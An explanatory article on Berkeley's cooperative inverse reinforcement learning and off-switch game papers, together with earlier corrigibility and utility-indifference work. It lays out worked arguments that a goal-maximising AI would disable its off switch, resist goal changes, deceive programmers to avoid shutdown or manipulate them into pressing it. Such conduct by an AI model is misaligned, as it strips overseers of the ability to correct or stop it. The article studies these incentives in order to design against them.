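# Berkeley's game-theoretic papers on robot deference and value learning, 2016–2017

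## The shutdown problem before 2016

In 2016 and 2017 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published four papers on how a machine should behave towards a person whose wishes it does not fully know. "Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot work for the same reward but only the human knows what it is. "The off-switch game" analyzes when such a robot would leave its off switch working, and "Should Robots be Obedient?" analyzes when it should follow a human's orders. "Inverse reward design" treats the objective an engineer writes down as evidence of what she meant. All four appeared at NeurIPS or IJCAI, two of the large AI conferences. The papers responded to two older worries that people had mostly argued about informally. One was that a capable machine might resist correction, and the other was that its makers might give it the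 wrong objective.

The senior authors, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, taught at Berkeley; Russell also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of three of the papers, and Smitha Milli, first author of "Should Robots be Obedient?", were students there. The group was based at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell led. CHAI's launch notice, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 29 August 2016. Most of the money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which recommended $5,555,550 over five years (Open Philanthropy, 2016). Russell already had smaller sums from the Future of Life Institute, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, but Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial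 new funding. CHAI's *About* page also lists CITRIS, a University of California research centre, as a sponsor. A renewal of $11,955,246 followed in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

### The argument from a fixed objective

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the first worry its best-known form. Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot and argued that, unless its designers took great care, it would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He explained the reasoning in a March 2008 talk, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so any action that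 leads to that outcome scores very low by the robot's own measure, and the robot avoids it. The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. Omohundro (2016) later condensed it to a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

Russell's version of the problem involves a robot sent to fetch coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits him with the short form, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he explained that a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch.

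It takes few assumptions to show that an agent can have an incentive to disable its off switch. Let V be the value of finishing the task, by the agent's own measure, p the probability that someone switches the agent off first, and c the value the agent loses by disabling the switch. If being shut down has zero value, leaving the switch alone yields (1 − p)V on average, and disabling it yields V − c. Disabling the switch therefore has the higher expected value whenever pV exceeds c, whatever the task is.

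The same logic applies to attempts to change the agent's goal. Omohundro argued that an agent will try to keep its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, from being changed, because the agent does best by its present function if it keeps pursuing it. He allowed a few unusual exceptions, such as an agent that adds a taste for retribution to its goals in order to deter an enemy. Understanding that its makers intended something else would not lead the agent to accept a correction, because it would still rate the corrected goal by the goal it has now.

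The argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown, but a simple program will still stop when someone presses the button because it cannot consider anything else. The premise most open to doubt is that advanced systems will behave like maximisers of a fixed utility function. Omohundro argued that they would, because a self-improving system would find and remove inconsistencies that waste its resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever.

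### Corrigibility and utility indifference

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to specify an agent that lacks these incentives. The first three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in the city of Berkeley but separate from the university. Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released the paper in October 2014, and the authors presented it at an AAAI workshop the following January.

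They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. That is a lot to formalise, so they shrank the problem to a shutdown button. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a first, untrusted attempt at stating their goals, the utility function U_N, and another function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function U that satisfies five conditions:

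1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause others to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine the utility functions for normal operation (U_N) and shutdown (U_S) is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10, an obedient shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers will press with probability 0.5. The agent's expected utility is 6. If it can deceive the programmers in a way that reduces the value of normal operation to 9 and the probability of a press to 0.1, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it has an incentive to deceive them. If shutdown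 is instead worth 20, the agent has an incentive to cause a press. Doing nothing yields 15, while making a press 90% likely, with the same reduction in the value of normal operation, yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. They add that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers would press it.

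With a shutdown payoff of exactly 10, neither trick pays. This is the idea behind utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced with a story about a guard whose finger rests on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that defects. An ordinary AI would act to take control of the detonator, or of the guard. One that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to. In the 2015 version, U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where a₁ is the agent's first action and

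f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁].

E is the expected value. The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown. The agent therefore expects the same utility with or without a press and gains nothing by steering towards either. Since f does not depend on the second action, an agent that sees the press still does best by shutting down.

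The formula breaks the condition on subagents because of how it values the first action. Whatever a₁ is, the expected value of U equals E[U_N | no press, a₁], so until the button is pressed the agent plans exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would ever press it. An agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, would need a little extra time to make the machines obey the shutdown command. It plans as though the command will never come, so it won't take that time, however little is needed. Even a heavy penalty for runaway machines in U_S makes no difference, because f offsets it.

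An agent can also fail by arranging its own shutdown whenever the news is bad. Let U_N be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that watches the toss expects 5. Suppose it can instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then "no press" implies heads, so the expectation conditional on no press is 10. The agent builds the arm, though it gains nothing real by doing so. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that expected its programmers to shut it down after what it counts as good news would have an incentive to modify the programmers.

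Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be solved by having the agent reason about what its action would cause instead of conditioning on the button staying unpressed. The building-site problem seemed harder to them. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the press cannot also spend effort on remaining stoppable, so the fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. Even U_S is hard to write down, because it is unclear whether a robot halfway through constructing a building should stop immediately or stay active for days to make the site safe. They suspected, but did not prove, that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, and left the problem open.

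### Interruptions during learning

The shutdown problem takes a different form in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. A warehouse robot, for example, might get 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so where the robot will be next depends on where it is and what it does now, not on where it was or what it did earlier.

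*Safely Interruptible Agents*, published by Orseau and Armstrong in 2016, the same year as the first Berkeley paper, describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task. Orseau and Armstrong propose modelling an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment. They call a learning agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it comes to act as it should if nobody were ever to interrupt it again. Q-learning, a common algorithm, already has this property because it updates its estimates using the best available next action, whatever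 the robot then does. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes, so interruptions affect what it learns, but a simple modification makes it safely interruptible. The proof for Q-learning applies in the limit of infinite time, in a finite environment where the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the human has designed a correct reward function, an assumption the Berkeley group dropped.

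### Treating the objective as unknown

Russell's magazine article already described the alternative in plain words. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and it should begin uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. He argued that such a robot gains from a working off switch because a person will press it to prevent something she does not want.

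As in the Berkeley papers, H is the human, R is the robot (or any other artificial agent), and θ is the unknown parameter that determines what H wants. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and must rely on observations that depend on it. For instance, R can see H's kitchen but not whether H prefers coffee or tea. R's belief is its probability distribution over what it cannot see, such as 50% coffee and 50% tea. In Bayesian updating, R revises this belief by multiplying the probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the latest observation, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour, as when a robot watches a person's morning routine and learns how much they value coffee.

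People make mistakes, so R also needs a model of how H's choices relate to her preferences. The usual one makes H noisily rational: she errs at random, and less often the more an error would cost her. If one option is better for her than the other by an amount U, the version in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives

P(H chooses it) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1, an H who prefers coffee by 2 takes coffee 88% of the time; one who prefers it by only 0.1 does so 52% of the time. As β approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and as it grows very large she might as well toss a coin. Now let R start at even odds between an H who prefers coffee by 2 and an H who prefers tea by 2. After she takes coffee once, R's belief in the coffee-drinker rises to 88%, and after a second cup to 98%.

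This works only if the truth about H is among the possibilities R considers. Misspecification is an error in R's model of H that R's uncertainty does not cover. If H wants plain hot water and R assigns that a prior probability of zero, observing H will never raise it, because each update multiplies zero by another number. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, includes ordinary programming errors among the causes of misspecification.

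Before the Berkeley papers existed, Soares and colleagues dismissed uncertainty about the utility function as a solution, with this sort of error in mind. Their example is a system built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to be able to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The system would consider evidence on whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. It is uncertain about the facts but certain about the rule for turning facts into values, and the mistake is in that rule. Researchers later disputed whether the Berkeley models escape this objection.

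Textbook theory also gave a reason to think that uncertainty about rewards would not change a robot's behavior. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent in an MDP that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average and behave exactly as before. If fetching the coffee is worth 10 or −2 with equal probability, R acts as if it were sure the value is 4, and disables its switch as readily as a robot that is sure. When a person is at the switch, however, R can learn more, because whether she presses it is evidence about what the action is worth to her. For R to use that evidence, the model has to include H as someone who chooses according to her preferences, rather than as another source of random shutdowns.

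## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the first of the four Berkeley papers, makes H and R players in the same game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had two objections to a seemingly easy way of giving a machine the right objective, which is to let it watch a person, infer her reward function by IRL, and act on that function.

The first problem with IRL is that R would adopt H's reward as its own. IRL can infer from most people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but R should help H get coffee rather than seek it for itself. This is easily solved by giving R the fixed objective of maximising H's reward, whatever it turns out to be. Learning about θ then only makes R better at pursuing that objective.

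The second complaint, which is harder to deal with, is that IRL assumes H goes about her task efficiently, as though R were not there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because R never finds out where she keeps the spare coffee or what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted R to learn would stop and show it these things. R might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup itself, even if it turned out badly. Standard IRL has no place for any of this, because H only performs the task while R watches.

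### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, which later work also calls an assistance game, is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩.

- S is the set of states of the world.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to H and to R.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of the next state s′, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward for a step if the true parameter is θ.
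- P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from P₀. Only H observes θ, but both players know P₀, so R's prior is common knowledge. At every step, both see the whole current state (an assumption that later researchers dropped), choose their actions, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but R does not observe it. R's policy, its rule for choosing actions, aims to maximise the reward using only past states and actions as input. If R could observe the reward, it could often work out θ without H's help.

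The shared reward gives H a reason to teach and R a reason to learn, although the definition includes neither activity. A better-informed R will earn more of H's reward, which is the only reward R has. Fern and colleagues (2014) had already modelled a robot that helps a person with a hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the robot's environment, which left the person with no incentive to teach.

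Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared their game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must design incentives for employees with their own desires. In AI, they argued, misalignment comes entirely from what the agent does not know, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. The model therefore assumes that R pursues H's reward as well as its information allows, and does not cover training failures that leave R with some other goal.

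### Turning two players into one

The aim is to find a pair of policies, one for H and one for R, that maximises expected total reward. When members of a team make private observations, each has to plan around what the others may have seen, and the general algorithms for such problems (decentralised POMDPs) take doubly exponential time. CIRL games are easier because the only private information is θ, which H learns at the start and which never changes.

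The proof uses an imaginary coordinator, a device that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took from control theory. The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it does not see θ. At each step it gives R an action and gives H a decision rule, such as "reach for the coffee pot if you want coffee, and fill the kettle if you want tea". H follows the rule for her own θ, and the coordinator sees her action and updates its belief about θ.

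The problem is now a POMDP with a single agent, the coordinator. Its hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so by Theorem 1 there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For example, a world with 100 states and 5 possible reward parameters gives 500. The reduction loses nothing, because H and R can each work out what the coordinator would tell them to do, and the coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies they might follow.

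A POMDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. Since the coordinator knows only what R knows, its belief about θ is R's belief. R can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its own belief, without remembering how it formed that belief, which makes the belief a sufficient statistic. If R is 98% sure that H wants coffee, it makes no difference whether it learned this from one very clear action or two fairly clear ones. To act optimally, H needs the state, R's belief and θ.

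The coordinator's large number of actions remains a problem. A decision rule assigns one of H's actions to every possible θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can pair each rule with any of R's actions. With three actions per player and six possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very challenging.

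### Acting on the average

They then turned to apprenticeship, a special case in which H and R take turns in a learning phase and R then acts alone in a deployment phase. By Theorem 2, the optimal R in deployment maximises reward for the mean of its belief about θ. The textbook averaging result from the previous section applies here because R will see no more of H's actions. If reward is linear in θ, the average reward function is the reward function for the average θ.

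The paper's example is a robot, R, that makes office supplies. Here θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much H cares about paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. R can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If its belief about θ has a mean of 0.5, it makes 50 of each, because that is worth 50 and either of the other batches has an expected worth of 45. It makes this choice whether it is certain that θ = 0.5 or thinks H is equally likely to care only about paperclips or only about staples.

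### Paperclips and staples

In the full example, H moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. R watches, makes its batch, and the game ends. R starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

Suppose H demonstrates as an expert would, by maximising the value of her own two items. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. If R expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5. The mean of its belief is then 0.25, which makes 90 staples worth 67.5 and the mixed batch 50, so it makes 90 staples. This is ordinary IRL, which is R's best response to an expert.

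The expert's policy, however, is not H's best response to this R. If H foresees what R will do, she is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ to her. She should make two staples only if 92(1 − θ) exceeds 51, so θ must be below 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. In between, she should make one of each.

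When θ = 0.49, H likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. But R then produces the mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of 4.1.

This counterexample proves Theorem 3, which states that in some apprenticeship games, H's best response to a robot that runs IRL violates IRL's assumption. R has no reason to change its behaviour. Under H's new rule, R can infer from two staples that θ is below 0.446, and 90 staples are still its best response. The two policies are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium.

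Teaching adds little on average in this example, raising the total from 69 to about 69.3 across all values of θ. Only an H with θ near 0.5 behaves differently, and she gains at most 5. Theorem 3 doesn't quantify the benefit of teaching.

### Teaching on a grid

The paper's experiment gives some idea of how large the effect can be in a richer task. H steers a robot around a grid for the first half while R observes, and R controls it for the second half. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each of which is strongest at one point on the map and fades with distance. R knows where those points are but not the weights, which make up θ and each lie between −1 and 1.

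R runs maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for a reward function under which H would be expected to collect the same amount of each feature as she did in the demonstration. The expert H simply maximises her reward along the way. The instructive H chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the amount of each feature that the path collects, and φ_θ is the amount R would expect from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward H earns on the path, the second is a penalty for misleading R, and η sets the balance between them. This approximates H's best response, which would take far longer to compute exactly.

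Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward parameters at random and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. Their main measure was regret, the reward lost because R acts on its estimate of θ instead of its true value. They also measured how far the paths predicted by the inferred reward diverged from those predicted by the true reward (the KL divergence), and the distance between the two reward functions, with lower values being better on all three measures.

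| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

In one illustration, the expert heads straight for the best area and stays there, so R learns where that area is and little else. The instructive H visits both good areas. With ten features, an instructive demonstration leaves R's estimate of the reward almost as far from the truth as an expert one does, but it reduces regret by nearly three quarters. R can evidently do well with a poor estimate if the errors don't affect where it should go.

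The paper describes the advantage of teaching as especially large with ten features. For regret, the gap is only slightly larger with ten features than with three (11.8 against 11.1), and on the other two measures it is larger with three. Hadfield-Menell reanalysed the same figures in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and also reported a larger gap with three features on those two measures. He took this to mean that three weights are easier to teach than ten.

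The thesis also shows that regret is lowest when R expects H to be good but fallible, even if H makes no mistakes. If R expects her to act almost at random, it learns nothing from what she does. If it expects her to be perfect, many values of θ predict the same path, so H cannot show R which one is hers.

These results come from simulation. The instructive H knows which algorithm R runs and plans her path accordingly. The measures include what R loses in deployment but not what H gives up while teaching. The experiment covers only one side of the cooperation the paper proposed, because H adapts to an ordinary IRL robot that only watches and doesn't adapt to her.

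### Solving larger games

Seeing both sides adapt requires solving the whole game, which was impractical for all but the smallest examples because there were so many decision rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this obstacle in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A Bellman update, the basic step in planning backwards from the end of a task, computes a plan's current value from the later values of its continuations. For a POMDP, a plan σ consists of an action a_R and a list v that gives the next plan to follow after each possible observation by R. In a CIRL game, R observes H's action.

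The coordinator has to try out every decision rule for H, though nearly all of them are absurd. Malik and colleagues pointed out that the planner already has what it needs to find the sensible one. It knows how R will respond to each of H's actions, and H knows θ, so the planner can work out her best action for each θ separately. The value of plan σ in state s, for an H with parameter θ, is then

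α_σ(s, θ) = r(s, θ) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α_v(a_H)(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and v(a_H) is the plan R follows after seeing a_H. With three actions and six possible values of θ, the planner evaluates 18 combinations for each plan where it would otherwise have gone through 729 rules. The result is still optimal, and the coordinator now chooses only among R's own actions.

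Malik and colleagues tested their method on a kitchen task in which H and R prepare ingredients for a meal and only H knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, exact planning took 395 seconds by the old method and 0.11 seconds by the new one, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory on a 16 GB machine, while the new one handled six recipes in a third of a second. With the same change, an approximate planner handled six and seven ingredients within a budget of 30,000 simulations, which neither of its two competitors managed. One of the games had about 10 billion states. Malik and colleagues acknowledged that this was still a long way from the real world.

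The solutions contain behaviour that nobody programmed in. In one game H wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and R begins by preparing meat. Under ordinary IRL, an H who wants soup picks any of the three ingredients at random, and an H who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread. If she picks bread, R's belief in the sandwich rises from 50% to only 60%, because bread was quite likely either way. In the CIRL solution, an H who wants soup always starts with tomatoes, and an H who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but R can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup. The CIRL pair prepared the right meal every time, while the pair using ordinary IRL failed in up to half of the cases, depending on the number of recipes.

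### Agreeing on what actions mean

Waiting means "sandwich" only if R interprets it that way. The planner computed both policies together, so they agreed on what each action meant, but a real H and R have no coordinator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that finding an optimal policy pair is not the same as solving the game, since the pair represents the best that H and R could do if they coordinated perfectly before H observed θ. In a footnote, they left the case of several equally good pairs to future work.

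The office-supply game shows how much H and R can lose by using different codes. Suppose both use the reverse code, in which two paperclips mean "I want staples". An H who cares only about staples then makes two worthless paperclips, and R makes 90 staples. Her total is 90, compared with 92 under the natural code. This is also an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by switching alone. But if H uses the natural code and R the reverse one, she makes two staples, R makes 90 paperclips, and her total is 2.

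In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) called rationality and prior coordination "nontrivial assumptions" where people are involved. Without them there is a regress, in which the robot needs a belief about what the human wants, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, and so on. To address this, Fisac and colleagues drew on research into how people teach each other. A pedagogic teacher chooses examples based on how the learner will interpret them, and a pragmatic learner interprets them knowing that the teacher chose them this way.

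In their version, H is noisily rational and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action, including the effect of the action on R's belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one in the previous section, so a larger value means fewer mistakes.) R uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule. The definition is circular, because Q depends on how R will interpret the action and R's interpretation depends on Q. The solution is a fixed point, where H's choice probabilities and R's interpretations are consistent with each other. The algorithm finds a fixed point for each step, working backwards from the last.

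Another example is set in a kitchen, where H wants soup but R initially believes that she wants salad. On her second turn, H waits. A literal R, which assumes that H acts as if R already knew her goal, learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic R reasons that H would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and revises its belief. H acts identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how R interprets her actions.

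With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. When H was perfectly rational, the figures were 100% and 71%. When H was very erratic (β = 1), they were 29% and 24%, so the pair's shared way of interpreting actions helped little when those actions were mostly noise.

This removes the need for perfect rationality but only partly removes the need for agreement. Fisac and colleagues noted that the fixed point may not be unique. If H can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, using the blue button to ask for the red object is as consistent as using it to ask for the blue one. People tend to settle on the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues left building that tendency into a robot for later work.

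Hadfield-Menell's thesis contains a more negative result, for a game in which H does not know at the start which of several options is best and R chooses for her. The pair can achieve optimal learning if H uses her actions purely as a code for what she has found out so far, but they can do arbitrarily badly if R decodes those actions by a different scheme.

*General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses whether H and R could find a shared code by playing for long enough. It contains a theorem that R has a policy under which both players approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither can improve on much by changing only its own. The theorem relies on the strong assumption that H is able to teach R, and the author calls the form of this assumption "somewhat cheating" because it bundles several steps into one. Reaching an equilibrium would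 not determine which code the players share, since the reverse code for paperclips and staples is also an equilibrium.

Another of Malik and colleagues' simulations, with three ingredients and four recipes, showed how much success depends on H's behaviour. When H taught as the CIRL solution prescribes, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if she was only noisily rational. When she acted as IRL assumes, without regard to what R would infer, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with people, which they described as very preliminary. It gave some encouraging signs that people act pedagogically towards a robot, and that a robot trained on CIRL can make better use of this than one trained on IRL.

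## The off-switch game

In a CIRL game, R can learn what H wants from anything she does, including pressing an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted as a preprint in November 2016 and presented at IJCAI in 2017, describes a CIRL game with only one decision by each player. They compared the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another simple model that represents many more complicated situations. They wrote that, at the extreme, H could represent the human race and R all AI systems together.

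### Three moves

R has an action a in mind, such as booking a hotel for H. Let U_a be what the action is worth to her, where zero is the value of R being off. H knows U_a. R has only a belief about it, and the true value may be negative. R moves first and has three options:

- It can act, which means doing a without giving H a chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can propose a and wait, written w(a). H then either lets R go ahead or switches it off.
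- It can switch itself off, written s.

| R's move | H chooses "off" | H chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Act (a) | U_a | U_a |
| Propose and wait (w(a)) | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off (s) | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are H's, and R's goal is to maximise them. Let π(U_a) be the probability that H lets R go ahead when the action is worth U_a to her. R's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U_a)·U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

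The first term of Δ is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. When Δ is positive, R leaves its switch working because that is the best way to pursue its goal. The model has no penalty for disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding one to future work, along with a longer list of options and a second human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that even a robot that knew H's utility function could need an off switch, because H might know some fact about the world that the robot lacks and see that its plan would be a disaster.

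### A switch that goes off at random

Suppose first that H lets R go ahead with a fixed probability q, regardless of U_a. Waiting is then worth q·E[U_a], which lies between 0 and E[U_a]. R can get 0 by switching itself off and E[U_a] by acting, so waiting can at best tie with the better of the two. If R expects the action to be worth 4 and q is 0.9, waiting yields 3.6 and acting yields 4. If it expects −4, waiting yields −3.6 and switching off yields 0.

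This R treats being switched off by H the same way as being struck by lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that earlier work on the shutdown problem had essentially modelled the programmers as this kind of outside event, which is why utility indifference could at best leave the agent with no preference about being switched off.

In *The Off Switch*, an undated set of talk slides, Hadfield-Menell approached the same problem from the designer's side. The designer wants a robot that is corrigible and also functional, meaning it doesn't simply turn itself off. Like the simplest combination of U_N and U_S, an ordinary reward function gives R a reason either to disable the switch or to shut itself down. People build off switches because they don't know in advance whether they will want the robot to stop or carry on, but an ordinary reward function forces them to decide at design time.

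He also considered penalising R for shutting itself down, but the designer would have to list and penalise every bad way of doing so. Another option he considered was to make R believe that shutdown will always come at exactly the right moment. If that is true, there is little need for a switch, and if it is false, R has a wrong model of the world. He concluded that R needs to value shutdown differently when H chooses it.

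### Why R waits for a rational H

A rational H lets R go ahead if U_a is zero or more and switches it off otherwise. By waiting, R gets every gain that acting would bring and none of the losses. Its advantage over acting is the expected loss it avoids, and its advantage over switching off is the expected gain it keeps. Δ is the smaller of the two:

Δ = min{E[−U_a | U_a < 0]·P(U_a < 0), E[U_a | U_a > 0]·P(U_a > 0)}.

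Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If R gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are positive and waiting is strictly best (Theorem 1).

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its worth to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0, so asking is worth 18 on average.

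R waits for a rational H even if it is almost sure that the action is good, but it gains less from waiting than it would if it were less sure. If Rob's range runs from −10 to 90, he is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same pattern for a normally distributed belief. The gain from waiting, Δ, grows with R's uncertainty and shrinks as the expected value of the action moves away from zero in either direction.

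A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by waiting for H's approval. If R is sure the action is worth 10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 by waiting for an H who is certain to approve. If H would wrongly press the switch even 1% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9, so R disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot, which in effect has a fixed objective, finds waiting optimal only if H is rational.

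### Deferring as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described R's reasoning as exactly analogous to a standard theorem on the value of information, which Neth credits to the statistician I. J. Good (1967), among others. Suppose an agent must choose from a set of actions and can first learn, at no cost, which of several possibilities E is true. Good's theorem is that

Σ P(E)·max E[utility of action | E] ≥ max E[utility of action],

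where the sum runs over the possibilities and each maximum is over the available actions. The reason is that the agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. If it does something else, that is because the new information made something else look better. In the off-switch game, H's decision gives R one piece of information, which is whether U_a is positive or negative.

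The analogy is imperfect because an agent in Good's theorem keeps all its options after it learns something, whereas an R that defers cannot act once H has switched it off. This difference can matter when H is fallible, but not when she is rational, because R would then always agree with her decision.

To show the gap, Neth supposes that Rob is 90% sure about the hotel and that Alice's answer has a small probability ε of being wrong, whichever answer is correct. Asking Alice and doing as she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40, the value of booking outright, once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, deferring is worth 39.7. Listening to Alice and then deciding for himself is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered. Good's theorem still holds for this Rob, who has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's opinion even though it wouldn't change his decision.

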